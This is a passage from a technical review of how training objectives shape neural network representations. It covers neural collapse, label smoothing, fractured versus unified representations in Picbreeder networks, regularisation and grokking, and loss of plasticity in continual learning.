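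Full collapse is a limit that ordinary training may not reach. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of it in a standard image network within the usual number of training steps. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found collapse on training images but not on test images. It is therefore more useful to ask how far a network has moved toward collapse than whether it has fully collapsed.

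### Measuring class separation

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measure this with an index of *class separation*:

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

Both terms are average cosine distances, where the distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The term d_within is the average over pairs of pictures from the same class, and d_total is the average over all pairs. Both averages include each picture paired with itself.

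Suppose a two-dimensional layer places a poodle at 0°, a beagle at 90°, a Siamese cat at 180° and a Persian cat at 270°. Within each class, the two pairs that match an animal with itself have distance 0 and the other two have distance 1, so d_within is 0.5. The average over all 16 pairs is 1, so R² is 0.5. The table shows what happens as the two members of each class move toward each other.

| Angle between members of a class | d_within | d_total | R² | Cosine with own class mean |
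|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three arrangements separate dogs from cats perfectly. But if the vectors and weights have fixed lengths, the score of the right class rises with the value in the last column, so the loss is lowest for the bottom row. A new classifier trained on this layer could still tell the poodle from the beagle in the top row, but no classifier could in the bottom row, because both dogs have the same representation there.

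### Nine losses on the same pictures

Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They trained eight networks with each of nine losses. To test transfer, they froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its penultimate layer, using eight other datasets. They then repeated the test with full fine-tuning, in which every layer could change.

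The table gives seven of the losses. Label smoothing softens the labels, sigmoid scores each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and the logit penalty penalises large scores. Logit normalisation fixes the overall size of the scores, and cosine softmax uses only the angles between vectors. All figures except class separation are percentages.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation (R²) | Car models, frozen | Car models, fine-tuned | Eight datasets, fine-tuned |
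|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 91.3 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 91.2 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 91.8 | 86.3 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 | 91.2 | 85.2 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 91.2 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.3 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 91.4 | 85.6 |

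Every alternative tested to softmax cross-entropy increased class separation, and all but squared error improved ImageNet accuracy by a statistically significant margin. But the frozen features of networks trained with these alternatives were worse for most other tasks. Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

These losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied just one setting of cosine softmax, the *temperature* τ, by which the loss divides each cosine to get a logit. If a picture's cosine with the right class exceeds its cosine with a wrong one by 0.1, the logits differ by 10 at τ = 0.01, which makes the right class about 22,000 times as probable. At τ = 0.08 they differ by 1.25, and the right class is only 3.5 times as probable. At a high temperature, pictures must therefore be closer to their class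 direction before the loss becomes small.

When τ rose from 0.01 to 0.05, ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.6%, while frozen accuracy on car models fell from 62.9% to 38.6%. Raising τ to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but reduced accuracy on cars to 25.7%. This second increase is the clearest evidence for premises 1 and 2, that a target determines which features survive and that some of the discarded ones would have been useful, because it made the features much worse for other tasks without improving ImageNet accuracy.

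Separation helped when the classes stayed the same. Kornblith and colleagues retrained only the output layer on 40,000 ImageNet pictures, and the networks with the most transferable features did worst. The alternative losses also almost always did better than softmax cross-entropy on altered versions of the ImageNet test. On one set of artistic renderings, accuracy rose from 36.8% with softmax cross-entropy to 38.7% with cosine softmax. So the same change in the target can improve robustness on familiar classes and make frozen features less useful for new ones.

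### What full fine-tuning recovered

Full fine-tuning removed most of the difference. Average accuracy over the eight datasets ranged only from 85.1% to 86.4% across all nine losses. On car models, the 45-point gap between softmax cross-entropy and squared error disappeared. On a flower dataset, accuracy with frozen features was 94.0% for softmax cross-entropy and under 47% for squared error, but fine-tuning raised these to 96.7% and 95.2%. The flower dataset has 2,040 training pictures, which is probably too few to have taught the network the features it needed from scratch.

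Kornblith and colleagues explain this by comparing the networks layer by layer. Networks trained with different losses had similar representations through the first two-thirds of their layers and differed consistently only in the last third, which fine-tuning also changes most. Earlier layers still held most of what the penultimate layer had lost, so the network as a whole still had these features but did not use them. This is strong evidence against premise 3, that later training cannot easily restore what was lost.

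SUN397, a dataset of scenes, was an exception. There, cosine softmax trailed softmax cross-entropy by 7.0 points with frozen features and still by 6.5 points after fine-tuning. Class separation alone doesn't explain this gap, since squared error separated classes more strongly but trailed by only 2.4 points after fine-tuning. The comparison also measures accuracy only after 20,000 training steps, with settings tuned separately for each loss and dataset. Some networks may have taken longer to reach their final accuracy, which would also be a loss of adaptability.

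### Label smoothing and what a teacher passes on

*Label smoothing* replaces a label of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others with a slightly softer target. If y_k is the original label for class k, the new one is

(1 − α)·y_k + α/K

With label smoothing at α = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for every other class. This requires the network to treat all wrong classes as equally unlikely. A toy poodle looks more like a miniature poodle than like a tench, a kind of fish, but the smoothed target penalises the network for giving the miniature poodle a higher probability than the tench.

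Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, plotted activations from the penultimate layer and saw broad clusters with ordinary labels and much tighter ones with smoothed labels. They then tested whether the lost detail mattered for *distillation*, in which a student network learns to match the probabilities that a teacher network gives to every class. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained on ordinary labels had an error of 0.67%, and its student had an error of 0.74%. Label smoothing reduced the teacher's error to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%.

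The digit experiment changed two things at once, because the teacher with ordinary labels also used dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. In a further experiment on small colour photographs, which did not have this problem, distilling from teachers trained on smoothed labels was no better, and sometimes worse, than training the student directly on such labels.

Researchers have since disputed how general the harm is. Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, found that smoothed teachers did not impair their students' accuracy, and that a more accurate teacher tended to produce a better student whether or not its labels had been smoothed. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, traced the disagreement to the distillation temperature,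 which controls how much the teacher's probabilities are flattened. At higher temperatures, a smoothed teacher makes the student's representations spread toward similar classes. The loss of information that Müller and colleagues found is therefore real, but it harms students only under some conditions.

Higher accuracy doesn't require this loss either. Label smoothing lowers the score of the right class even when the network has ranked a wrong class above it. *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead lowers the highest score, whichever class it belongs to. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy was 77.7% with this method, 76.9% with label smoothing and 76.4% with ordinary labels. Its frozen accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, was 81.0% with MaxSup, 74.6% with label smoothing and 81.4% with ordinary labels. Kornblith and colleagues had measured a drop of only 0.8 points from label smoothing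 on the same dataset, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the training and testing procedure.

### Recent results that disagree

Harun and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of collapse without its drawbacks by confining it to the end of the network. They added a term to the loss that keeps representations spread out in the main body, and placed a small frozen block after it that encourages collapse. With VGG17, an older image network, new classifiers mislabelled 66.4% of pictures from eight other datasets when they used the collapsed block's output and 41.9% when they used the main body's. With an ordinary VGG17, the error was 49.5%.

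The collapsed block was better at detecting unfamiliar pictures. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, the block wrongly accepted 65.1% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 87.6% for the main body and 94.9% for the ordinary network. Error on the original classes rose only from 12.2% to 12.6%. But the added loss term does not fully explain the better transfer. Harun and colleagues had also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales activity using statistics from each batch of pictures, and when they restored it, transfer error rose back to 52.0%. A small vision transformer, a different type of network, showed almost no improvement in transfer.

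Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps with detecting unfamiliar inputs. Harun and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Haas and colleagues as evidence that it does, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites the same study as showing that nearly collapsed representations make unfamiliar inputs harder to separate from familiar ones.

Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) disagree most sharply about transfer. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, they designed losses that bring a network closer to collapse and found that its frozen features transferred better. Average performance on eight datasets was 70.7 with their best loss, 67.0 with softmax cross-entropy, and 54.6 with another method that promotes collapse by fixing the output weights at equal angles before training. The amount of collapse can't determine how well features transfer, since both methods increased collapse but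 one improved transfer and the other worsened it.

The positive result from Koromilas and colleagues has weaknesses. On car models, their softmax baseline reached 25.9% and their best loss 38.1%, both far below the 60.3% that Kornblith and colleagues got from softmax cross-entropy, so the new loss may partly have made up for a weak baseline. Koromilas and colleagues also measured collapse in networks trained on small-image datasets, not in the networks that produced the transfer results. And they did not test transfer from broad classes to narrower ones within them, such as from dogs to breeds, where collapse should do the most damage.

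Which differences disappear may matter more than how many. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) studies networks that learn without labels. It proposes that learning a new task from a few examples requires collapse only along the directions that separate the new classes, and that variation in other directions can remain without interfering. A single number such as R² can't distinguish collapse along the separating directions from collapse along others.

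How finely the labels divide the images also affects what a network learns. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) found that networks pretrained on the finest labels of a large image collection did better on ImageNet than networks pretrained on coarser groupings of the same labels. The paper also proves that, for data with a suitable hierarchy, a network trained on coarse labels learns only the common features well, while one trained on fine labels also learns rarer ones. The benefit of fine labels depends on how well they match the later task. Both sets of labels are fixed in advance, so the comparison supports the idea that a narrow target, here the coarse labels, does more harm than a broad one.

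### Why next-word prediction resists collapse

A language model in pretraining is also a classifier, with each possible next token as a class. Full collapse would give the same representation to all passages that continue with the same token. But the model must also predict how likely the other tokens are, which depends on the passage.

Suppose two passages are equally common, and the next word is always "tea" or "coffee". The probability of "tea" is 0.8 after the first passage and 0.3 after the second. A model that distinguishes the passages can reach an average loss of 0.556. A model that represents them identically must make the same prediction for both. Its best prediction is 0.55 for "tea", which gives a loss of 0.688. The difference, 0.132, is the information that the passage carries about the next word, so the training target penalises the model for collapsing the two passages into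 one representation.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, turns this into a lower bound, under which representations within a category of words must vary at least in proportion to the information that context carries about which of those words comes next. He proves the bound for the binary case and conjectures it in general. He also measured 14 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, differences between contexts that preceded the same token made up 79 to 91% of all variation in a late layer. In the exception, GPT-2 XL, they made up 69%, and the arrangement of word categories was unusually distorted.

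That 79 to 91% doesn't show that the models keep everything a later task might need. Abrahao found that information was linked to how far apart a category's words lay from one another, but not to total variation, so much of the retained variation could be of little use. Still, the result means that we can't directly apply findings about image labels to pretraining on text, where the pressure that erases differences between dogs is largely absent.

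Distillation also suggests that detailed predictions matter in language models. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) compares the measured benefit of a teacher model during pretraining with the calculated benefit of label smoothing. Smoothing should help most on easy tokens, but the teacher helped most on hard ones, so the teacher's probabilities contributed something that uniform smoothing doesn't.

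Fine-tuning has a narrower target than pretraining, which makes it more comparable to training an image classifier. However, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* reports no strong evidence of collapse when BERT, an older language model, was trained for a standard number of steps to classify comments and sentence pairs. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on example answers or human preferences improved results on data like the training data but reduced robustness on other data. This fine-tuning also spread the model's representations over more dimensions, so a language model can become less robust without the collapse seen in image classifiers.

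## Networks with the same output and different internal structure

Neural collapse erases distinctions that a later task might need. A network could also keep all these distinctions but organise them badly. Kumar and colleagues propose that this tends to happen when developers train a network toward a specific objective. They call this the *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* and use it to challenge "representational optimism", the belief that good internal structure develops on its own as models grow and their scores improve.

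A representation is *fractured* if separate parts of a network do the same job in different contexts. When Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it was right in all three attempts. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it was wrong in all three, which suggests that it had more than one procedure for adding. A representation is *entangled* if properties that should vary independently affect each other. In an image generator, for example, the units that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage in the background.

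A *unified* representation, the opposite of a fractured one, uses one mechanism in every context, so the same procedure adds up pencils or chickens. A *factored* representation, the opposite of an entangled one, has separate mechanisms for independent properties. In one network that draws an apple, for example, changing a single weight swings the stem and leaves the rest of the apple unchanged.

### A picture with one row of pixels

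Two networks can produce the same output and still differ in internal structure. Suppose a picture is a single row of pixels, with positions x from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and the pixel at x should have brightness |x|. The network has three hidden units. One computes |x| everywhere, one computes |x| on the right half and 0 on the left, and one computes |x| on the left half and 0 on the right. The output is their sum, weighted by w, a and b respectively.

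The representation is unified with weights (1, 0, 0), where one unit draws both sides, and fractured with weights (0, 1, 1), where each side has its own unit. Both produce the same picture with zero loss, so the target does not favor either. As with the thermometers, the final weights depend on the starting point. Gradient descent ends at (0, 1, 1) if it starts from (−1, ½, ½), and at a mixture of the two, (⅔, ⅓, ⅓), if it starts from (0, 0, 0).

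The two networks respond differently when a weight changes. Adding 0.5 to w in the unified network brightens both edges to 1.5. Adding 0.5 to a in the fractured network brightens only the right edge, so the picture is no longer symmetric.

### How the skull experiment worked

Kumar and colleagues made the same comparison with real networks and a picture of a skull. They used *compositional pattern-producing networks*, each of which draws one picture. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's output. Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can map and inspect every unit.

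The original skull came from the Picbreeder website. A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and selected one or more as parents, and the software mutated their networks to make the next 15. The networks started small, and mutations occasionally added units and connections. Nobody set an overall goal. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the surviving dataset holds 9,758 published pictures with their ancestry.

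Evolved networks have irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. When Kumar and colleagues put random weights into the skull's original wiring and applied gradient descent, all three runs got stuck. They therefore converted the network into ordinary layers, adding units that copy a value forward wherever a connection had skipped a layer. The converted network performs exactly the same computation as the evolved one, so gradient descent could in principle reach the evolved solution in the layered version.

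They then gave the converted network new random weights and trained it on the finished skull for 100,000 steps. Every step used all 256 × 256 pixels, and the loss was the average squared error in the colours. The trained network drew a skull that looked the same as the original.

The two networks' hidden-unit maps looked very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Only 24 of its maps were new patterns; the rest repeated earlier ones. The trained network had a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns, and the two sides of the skull became symmetric only at the output layer.

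*Weight sweeps* showed a similar contrast. In a sweep, researchers vary one weight over a range and redraw the picture at each value. In the evolved skull, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained skull, sweeps distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues report the same pattern for a butterfly and an apple. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) had earlier used sweeps to study why some Picbreeder networks were so easy to evolve further.

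### What the experiment measured

Kumar and colleagues measured the output error and counted the new patterns. They judged by eye whether the maps were well organised and whether a sweep changed the picture meaningfully, though they could easily have measured symmetry, for instance by correlating each map with its mirror image. They selected sweeps to print, aiming to show both networks at their best while remaining representative, and published the full set.

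They addressed two technical objections. The first is that a well-organised feature might be spread over many units, so that no single map shows it. To test this, they redrew the trained skull's maps along the directions in which each layer's activity varied most, and the maps looked only slightly more orderly. They also varied random combinations of weights, which again produced meaningful changes in the evolved network and distortions in the trained one. The second objection is that evolved networks use an unusual mix of units, such as sine and Gaussian functions, but networks built only from a standard type of unit also had disorderly maps after training.

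A larger limitation is that the experiment did not measure adaptability. Kumar and colleagues argue that fracture makes later learning harder, because small weight changes break regularities instead of building on them, but they only swept the weights and did not retrain either skull network on a new picture.

The row of pixels shows why that test is necessary. Suppose the new target doubles the brightness, but the new training data cover only the right half. Starting from (1, 0, 0), gradient descent moves to (1.5, 0.5, 0). Starting from (0, 1, 1), it moves to (0.5, 1.5, 1). Both networks now have a brightness of 2 at the right edge and 1.5 at the left, so they learned exactly the same thing even though they responded differently to a sweep.

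This happens because the example only adjusts the weights on three fixed units. In a deep network, the units themselves change during training, so the internal organisation can affect what the network learns next. Sweeping one weight doesn't measure the size of this effect, because gradient descent changes all the weights together.

### Is the fixed target to blame?

The evolved and trained skull networks differ in much more than whether they had a target. Picbreeder's networks began small and grew, while the trained network started at full size with random weights. Kumar and colleagues think this growth probably explains part of the result. They also stress the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull, and later changes built on that symmetry.

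Another difference is that people chose which Picbreeder networks survived, and people like symmetry. They also chose among mutated copies, and a mutation changes weights much as a sweep does. A network whose mutations mostly produced poor images would have given visitors nothing worth selecting. Picbreeder therefore favoured networks that do well in weight sweeps, while the other skull's training did not reward this. That selection may explain the contrast in the sweeps as much as the absence of a goal does.

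To isolate the effect of the target, researchers would need to vary it while holding the search method constant. The attempts to re-evolve known Picbreeder pictures come closest, because they used the same evolutionary software with a fixed target. The successful runs produced larger networks than the originals, which Kumar and colleagues read as a hint that open-ended search matters more than the evolutionary algorithm. But those attempts removed human choice as well as adding a target, and a larger network isn't necessarily more fractured. Kumar and colleagues couldn't test gradient descent without a fixed target, because there is no established method for it.

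Earle and colleagues, who include Kumar, had AI models that can interpret images play Picbreeder with no set objective. The researchers judged the human archive to be more varied and evocative, and people took bigger leaps between published pictures. On a measure of how much the pictures in an archive differ visually, the AI models in the default setup scored 0.614 and random choices scored 0.612. So removing the goal is not enough to reproduce what people did on Picbreeder. Earle and colleagues studied the pictures, though, and did not try to reproduce the quality of the networks' representations.

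In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, an independent group, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), changed the wiring but still used gradient descent to train networks toward the finished picture. When they preserved the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and randomised its other weights, training produced partly symmetric units. They also developed a pruning method that takes a trained network, finds pairs of units in the same layer with very similar maps, deletes one of each pair, and retrains the rest. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining maps were clearer and more symmetric. Three standard pruning methods cut the network to the same number of weights but did not produce comparable structure.

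Do and colleagues also tried to replace human judgment with a score. They changed each nonzero weight slightly, used an AI model to check whether the picture still showed a skull, and calculated the share of weights for which it did. This is a useful start, but a weight that has no effect also passes the test, so the score measures how well the picture survives a change and gives little information about whether the change was meaningful.

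Do and colleagues' results weaken the case against the fixed target, since networks trained toward the same kind of target were more orderly or less so depending on their wiring and depth. But the orderly structure was hard to get. The score peaked at a particular number of layers, different for each picture, and fell quickly on either side. When one network was trained on three pictures, the orderly structure disappeared. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that a network might unify its representation if it had to draw many skulls. The three-picture result doesn't support that idea, though three unrelated pictures are not a fair test of it.

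### From one picture to a language model

Kumar and colleagues call their work a position paper and describe the pictures as a toy domain. They do not claim that gradient descent always causes fracture, and they expect other methods that pursue a single fixed objective to cause it too. They also say that more data or the architecture of modern models may already reduce the problem.

The evidence Kumar and colleagues give from language models is mostly inconsistent behaviour, such as GPT-3 getting a sum wrong when the objects were chickens. GPT-4 got that sum right for every kind of object. Kumar and colleagues reply that a later model may have unified its arithmetic, or may have seen enough examples to hide that its arithmetic is still fractured. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour, because correct answers don't count against it.

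Kumar and colleagues expected fracture to do the most damage at the frontier of knowledge, where training data are scarce. This prediction is easier to question, because models solved open mathematical problems at that frontier in 2026. Fracture may still make such work less efficient, but it has not prevented it.

Evidence about the models' internal structure is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a network trained on Othello, which tracked the board with a large collection of narrow rules, many specific to a few squares. But some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, a structure about as tidy as any in Picbreeder.

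Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues without experiments that minimising average error systematically produces fractured representations, because different internal mechanisms can fit the same observations and the data do little to favour the right one. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a reason to expect networks to represent independent parts of the world separately, which takes fewer dimensions. For five parts with three possible states each, a full joint description needs 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, while separate descriptions need 5 × 2 = 10. Limited space could therefore favour separate representations even if the target rewarded only prediction. The smaller representation is lossless only when the parts really are independent.

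### A learned penalty for irregularity

If the target doesn't determine a network's internal structure, developers could add a loss term that favours regular structure. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are UFOs Real?* while keeping gradient descent and the fixed target. Their team includes Lehman and Stanley, two of the hypothesis's original proposers, so this is not an independent test.

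The method adds a second network, a *unified factored organizer*. It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct it. Here the input is the activity inside the main network. Regular patterns survive the squeeze better than irregular ones, so the reconstruction error can serve as a penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ · reconstruction error

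The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. It starts at zero so that the main network can begin to learn its task, then rises. The method rescales all activity before the squeeze, because otherwise the main network could reduce the penalty just by shrinking its activity.

The two networks take turns learning, with the main network adjusting its weights to lower the total loss and the autoencoder adjusting its own to improve its reconstructions. But the autoencoder learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best, in some runs the best tenth. If it learned from everything, it would gradually learn to reconstruct the irregular patterns too, and the pressure on the main network to change them would fade.

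Sheppard and colleagues first trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly. The ordinary network had a few hidden units with symmetric maps. Networks trained with the penalty had more, and some of their units showed the butterfly's main shape. Sheppard and colleagues judged this by eye, as Kumar and colleagues had. The quality varied with the random seed, and some runs drew the butterfly badly.

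### Faster generalisation in modular division

The second experiment concerns *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to answer new questions correctly only much later. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 5/3 is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems, and the researchers recorded when it first answered at least 99% of the other half correctly.

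In one typical run with weight decay, a standard way to speed up grokking, but without the new penalty, the network fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps and took about 79,000 to reach 99% on problems it hadn't trained on. Over eight random seeds, the median with weight decay alone was 98,000 steps.

The table shows the medians when Sheppard and colleagues added the penalty to weight decay. They applied it either to the hidden units or to the *attention weights*, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier token. The penalty covered either one component across many problems or a whole layer's components on one problem. The last two columns are controls.

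| Activity under the penalty | Autoencoder learns from its best reconstructions | Autoencoder learns from everything | Autoencoder stays random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention weight, many problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| A layer's attention weights, one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| One hidden unit, many problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| A layer's hidden units, one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

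The best version needed about one-twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone, and all eight of its runs succeeded. Without weight decay, it needed a median of 11,000 steps, compared with 1,255,000 for a network with no regularisation, but two of its eight runs failed. The version that applied the penalty to single hidden units failed in seven of its eight runs without weight decay.

The factor of 12 is measured in training steps and excludes the autoencoder's extra computation. Sheppard and colleagues also tuned the penalty by trial and error, but chose the strength of weight decay because it gave reliable grokking at around 100,000 steps. A baseline tuned for speed might have narrowed the gap. Still, the effect is large, and the controls suggest that selective learning contributes to it.

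### Too tight a target, or too loose a loss?

These results suggest that much of the delay in generalising came from the choice of regularisation, not from the fixed target. The task was the same in every run, and changing only the regularisation changed how soon the network found a general solution. Even ordinary weight decay cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 98,000, a factor of about 13. All eight networks trained without regularisation eventually generalised too, although they had settled on memorised answers early.

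The row of pixels behaves similarly. A small amount of weight decay moves the fractured solution (0, 1, 1) to the mixture (⅔, ⅓, ⅓), which produces the same picture with smaller weights. A penalty on a and b alone moves it all the way to (1, 0, 0). All three solutions fit the target, so the penalty determines which one training reaches.

Sheppard and colleagues similarly conclude that ordinary loss functions are underspecified. Like D'Amour and colleagues, they would add constraints, in this case by asking for regular internal structure as well as correct outputs. But the single-minded pursuit of a target may still be partly to blame, because they also think the penalty works by pulling the search off the direct path to the target, much as wandering did for Picbreeder's visitors.

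Neither experiment tested learning on a new task. The modular-division result concerns unseen problems of the same kind, and Sheppard and colleagues leave continual learning to future work. The penalty could reduce adaptability in some cases. In the row of pixels, a later task that brightens only the right edge needs the weight a, which the penalty holds at zero. The penalty may have had a similar effect on the butterfly, since both successful networks that Sheppard and colleagues present drew its small body slightly less accurately than the ordinary network did. Butterflies and modular arithmetic are very regular, so designers could be confident that regularity was worth favouring, but they would have less reason for confidence in a domain where the exceptions matter.

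## Loss of plasticity: when networks become slower to learn

Researchers test *plasticity*, a network's ability to learn from new data, by training already trained networks on new tasks. These tests are the most direct evidence on premise 3, that later training cannot easily restore what was lost. Sweeping the weights of a skull network, by contrast, doesn't show how well it would learn to draw something else.

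A network that trains on French and then on German has forgotten if its French gets worse, and has lost plasticity if the French training makes it learn German more slowly. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers measure plasticity by learning speed, others by performance after a fixed amount of training, and others by comparison with an untrained network. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the last of these measures, under which a network that learns more slowly than it once did has not lost plasticity if it still learns faster than an untrained one.

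Developers sometimes give up plasticity on purpose to protect old abilities. Suppose the thermometer model has weights (1, 0), which are right for y = x1, and must now learn y = x2 from independent readings. Its developers add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the old weights. Training then ends at (λ/(1 + λ), 1/(1 + λ)). With λ = 0, the error is 0 on the new task and 2 on the old one. With λ = 1, it is 1/2 on both, and with λ = 3, it is 1.125 on the new task and 0.125 on the old one. This is the stability–plasticity trade-off. Loss of plasticity is worse than this trade-off, because a network can become slow to learn without remembering old tasks any better.

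### Two thousand image tasks

Psychologists noticed loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, a preprint first posted in 2023, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) looked for it in modern networks. They made a sequence of 2,000 tasks from ImageNet. In each task, a network learned to distinguish two classes by training on 600 pictures of each for 250 passes. It then moved on to two new classes, with its output layer reset and its other weights carried over.

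The pairs of classes were chosen at random, so later tasks were no harder on average. Accuracy was 89% on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear classifier achieves. The researchers tried many network designs and training settings, which affected when the decline began but rarely prevented it.

The version published in *Nature*, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), adds further tests. In one, a network learned to classify images into 100 classes, which were introduced five at a time. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting could not explain the result. Its earlier training helped at first, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100 classes.

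In another test, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot adapted worse and worse. When they kept the friction constant, so that neither the reward nor the environment changed, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the robot was failing every episode. Of these experiments, this is the closest to training on one fixed target, although the robot's data still changed whenever its way of walking did.

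### What goes wrong inside the network

Some units die, meaning that they output 0 for every input and stop learning. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a ReLU receives x1 − 5, and x1 never rises above 3. The unit outputs 0 for every reading, and a slight change to its weights leaves the output at 0, so gradient descent never moves them. The thermometer model with weights (1, 0) was not stuck like this, because w2 started to move as soon as the data required it. Dohare and colleagues counted dead units in a network that learned 800 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels scrambled differently. In one setting, up to a quarter of the units died. Researchers call units *dormant* if they are nearly inactive but not necessarily dead.

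Weights also tend to grow, and large weights take longer to change. With Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, one update moves a weight by roughly the step size at most, however large the weight is. At a step size of 0.001, reversing the sign of a weight takes about 100 updates if the weight is 0.1 and about 5,000 if it is 5.

The representation may also lose variety. The *effective rank* of a layer is e^H, where H is the entropy of the shares of its activity along each independent direction. Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while one share of 97% and three of 1% give about 1.2, so the layer in the second case behaves almost as if it had a single unit. The network then has few distinctions to build on when it starts a new task.

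A fourth explanation is *curvature*, or how sharply the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. For example, if the loss is ½(100u² + v²), where u and v are two weights, a gradient step of size η multiplies u by 1 − 100η and v by 1 − η. u shrinks only if η is below 0.02, which means v shrinks by less than 2% per step. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a single step of size 1 would reach the minimum.

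Lyle and colleagues produced a similar imbalance deliberately. They trained networks to output a random number for each picture of a digit, with the same constant added to every number. They then trained the networks to fit new random numbers. The larger the constant was, the worse the networks fit the new numbers, mainly because one direction of the representation had come to encode the constant and was much larger than the others. The first targets never changed during training, so training toward a fixed target can impair later learning. But the targets were equally detailed whatever the constant was, so the impairment came from their size rather than their narrowness.

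The same researchers found that sudden changes do more harm than gradual ones. When they replaced 1% of a dataset's labels at a time, the network hardly declined, but it declined much faster when they replaced larger shares at once, even with the same total number of replacements. They conclude that several mechanisms operate independently, and that fixing one can leave the others in place.

None of these signs reliably predicts whether a network can learn a particular task. Wang and colleagues prove this with a constructed example. Their network has 100 possible inputs and an effective rank of 98, which looks healthy. But it produces no activity for two of the inputs, the only ones for which the new task requires a nonzero answer, so gradient descent never makes progress. The example is artificial, but it shows that counting features can't establish whether the ones a later task needs have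 survived.

### Resetting the least useful units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is *continual backpropagation*. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the slopes for gradient descent, and training normally begins from small random weights. Continual backpropagation keeps supplying new random weights throughout training. After each update, it estimates how useful every hidden unit is:

utility = |h − h̄| · (sum of outgoing weights) / (sum of incoming weights)

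Here h is the unit's output, h̄ is its average output, and both sums use absolute values. A unit scores highly if its output varies and strongly affects the next layer. Large incoming weights lower the score because they make the unit slow to change.

The algorithm keeps a running average of this utility score for each unit and resets the tiny fraction of units with the lowest averages. Each reset unit gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it does not disturb what the network already does. The zero weights also give it a utility of zero, so the algorithm protects it from another reset for a period such as 100 updates. In a layer of 2,000 units, a typical setting replaces one unit every five updates.

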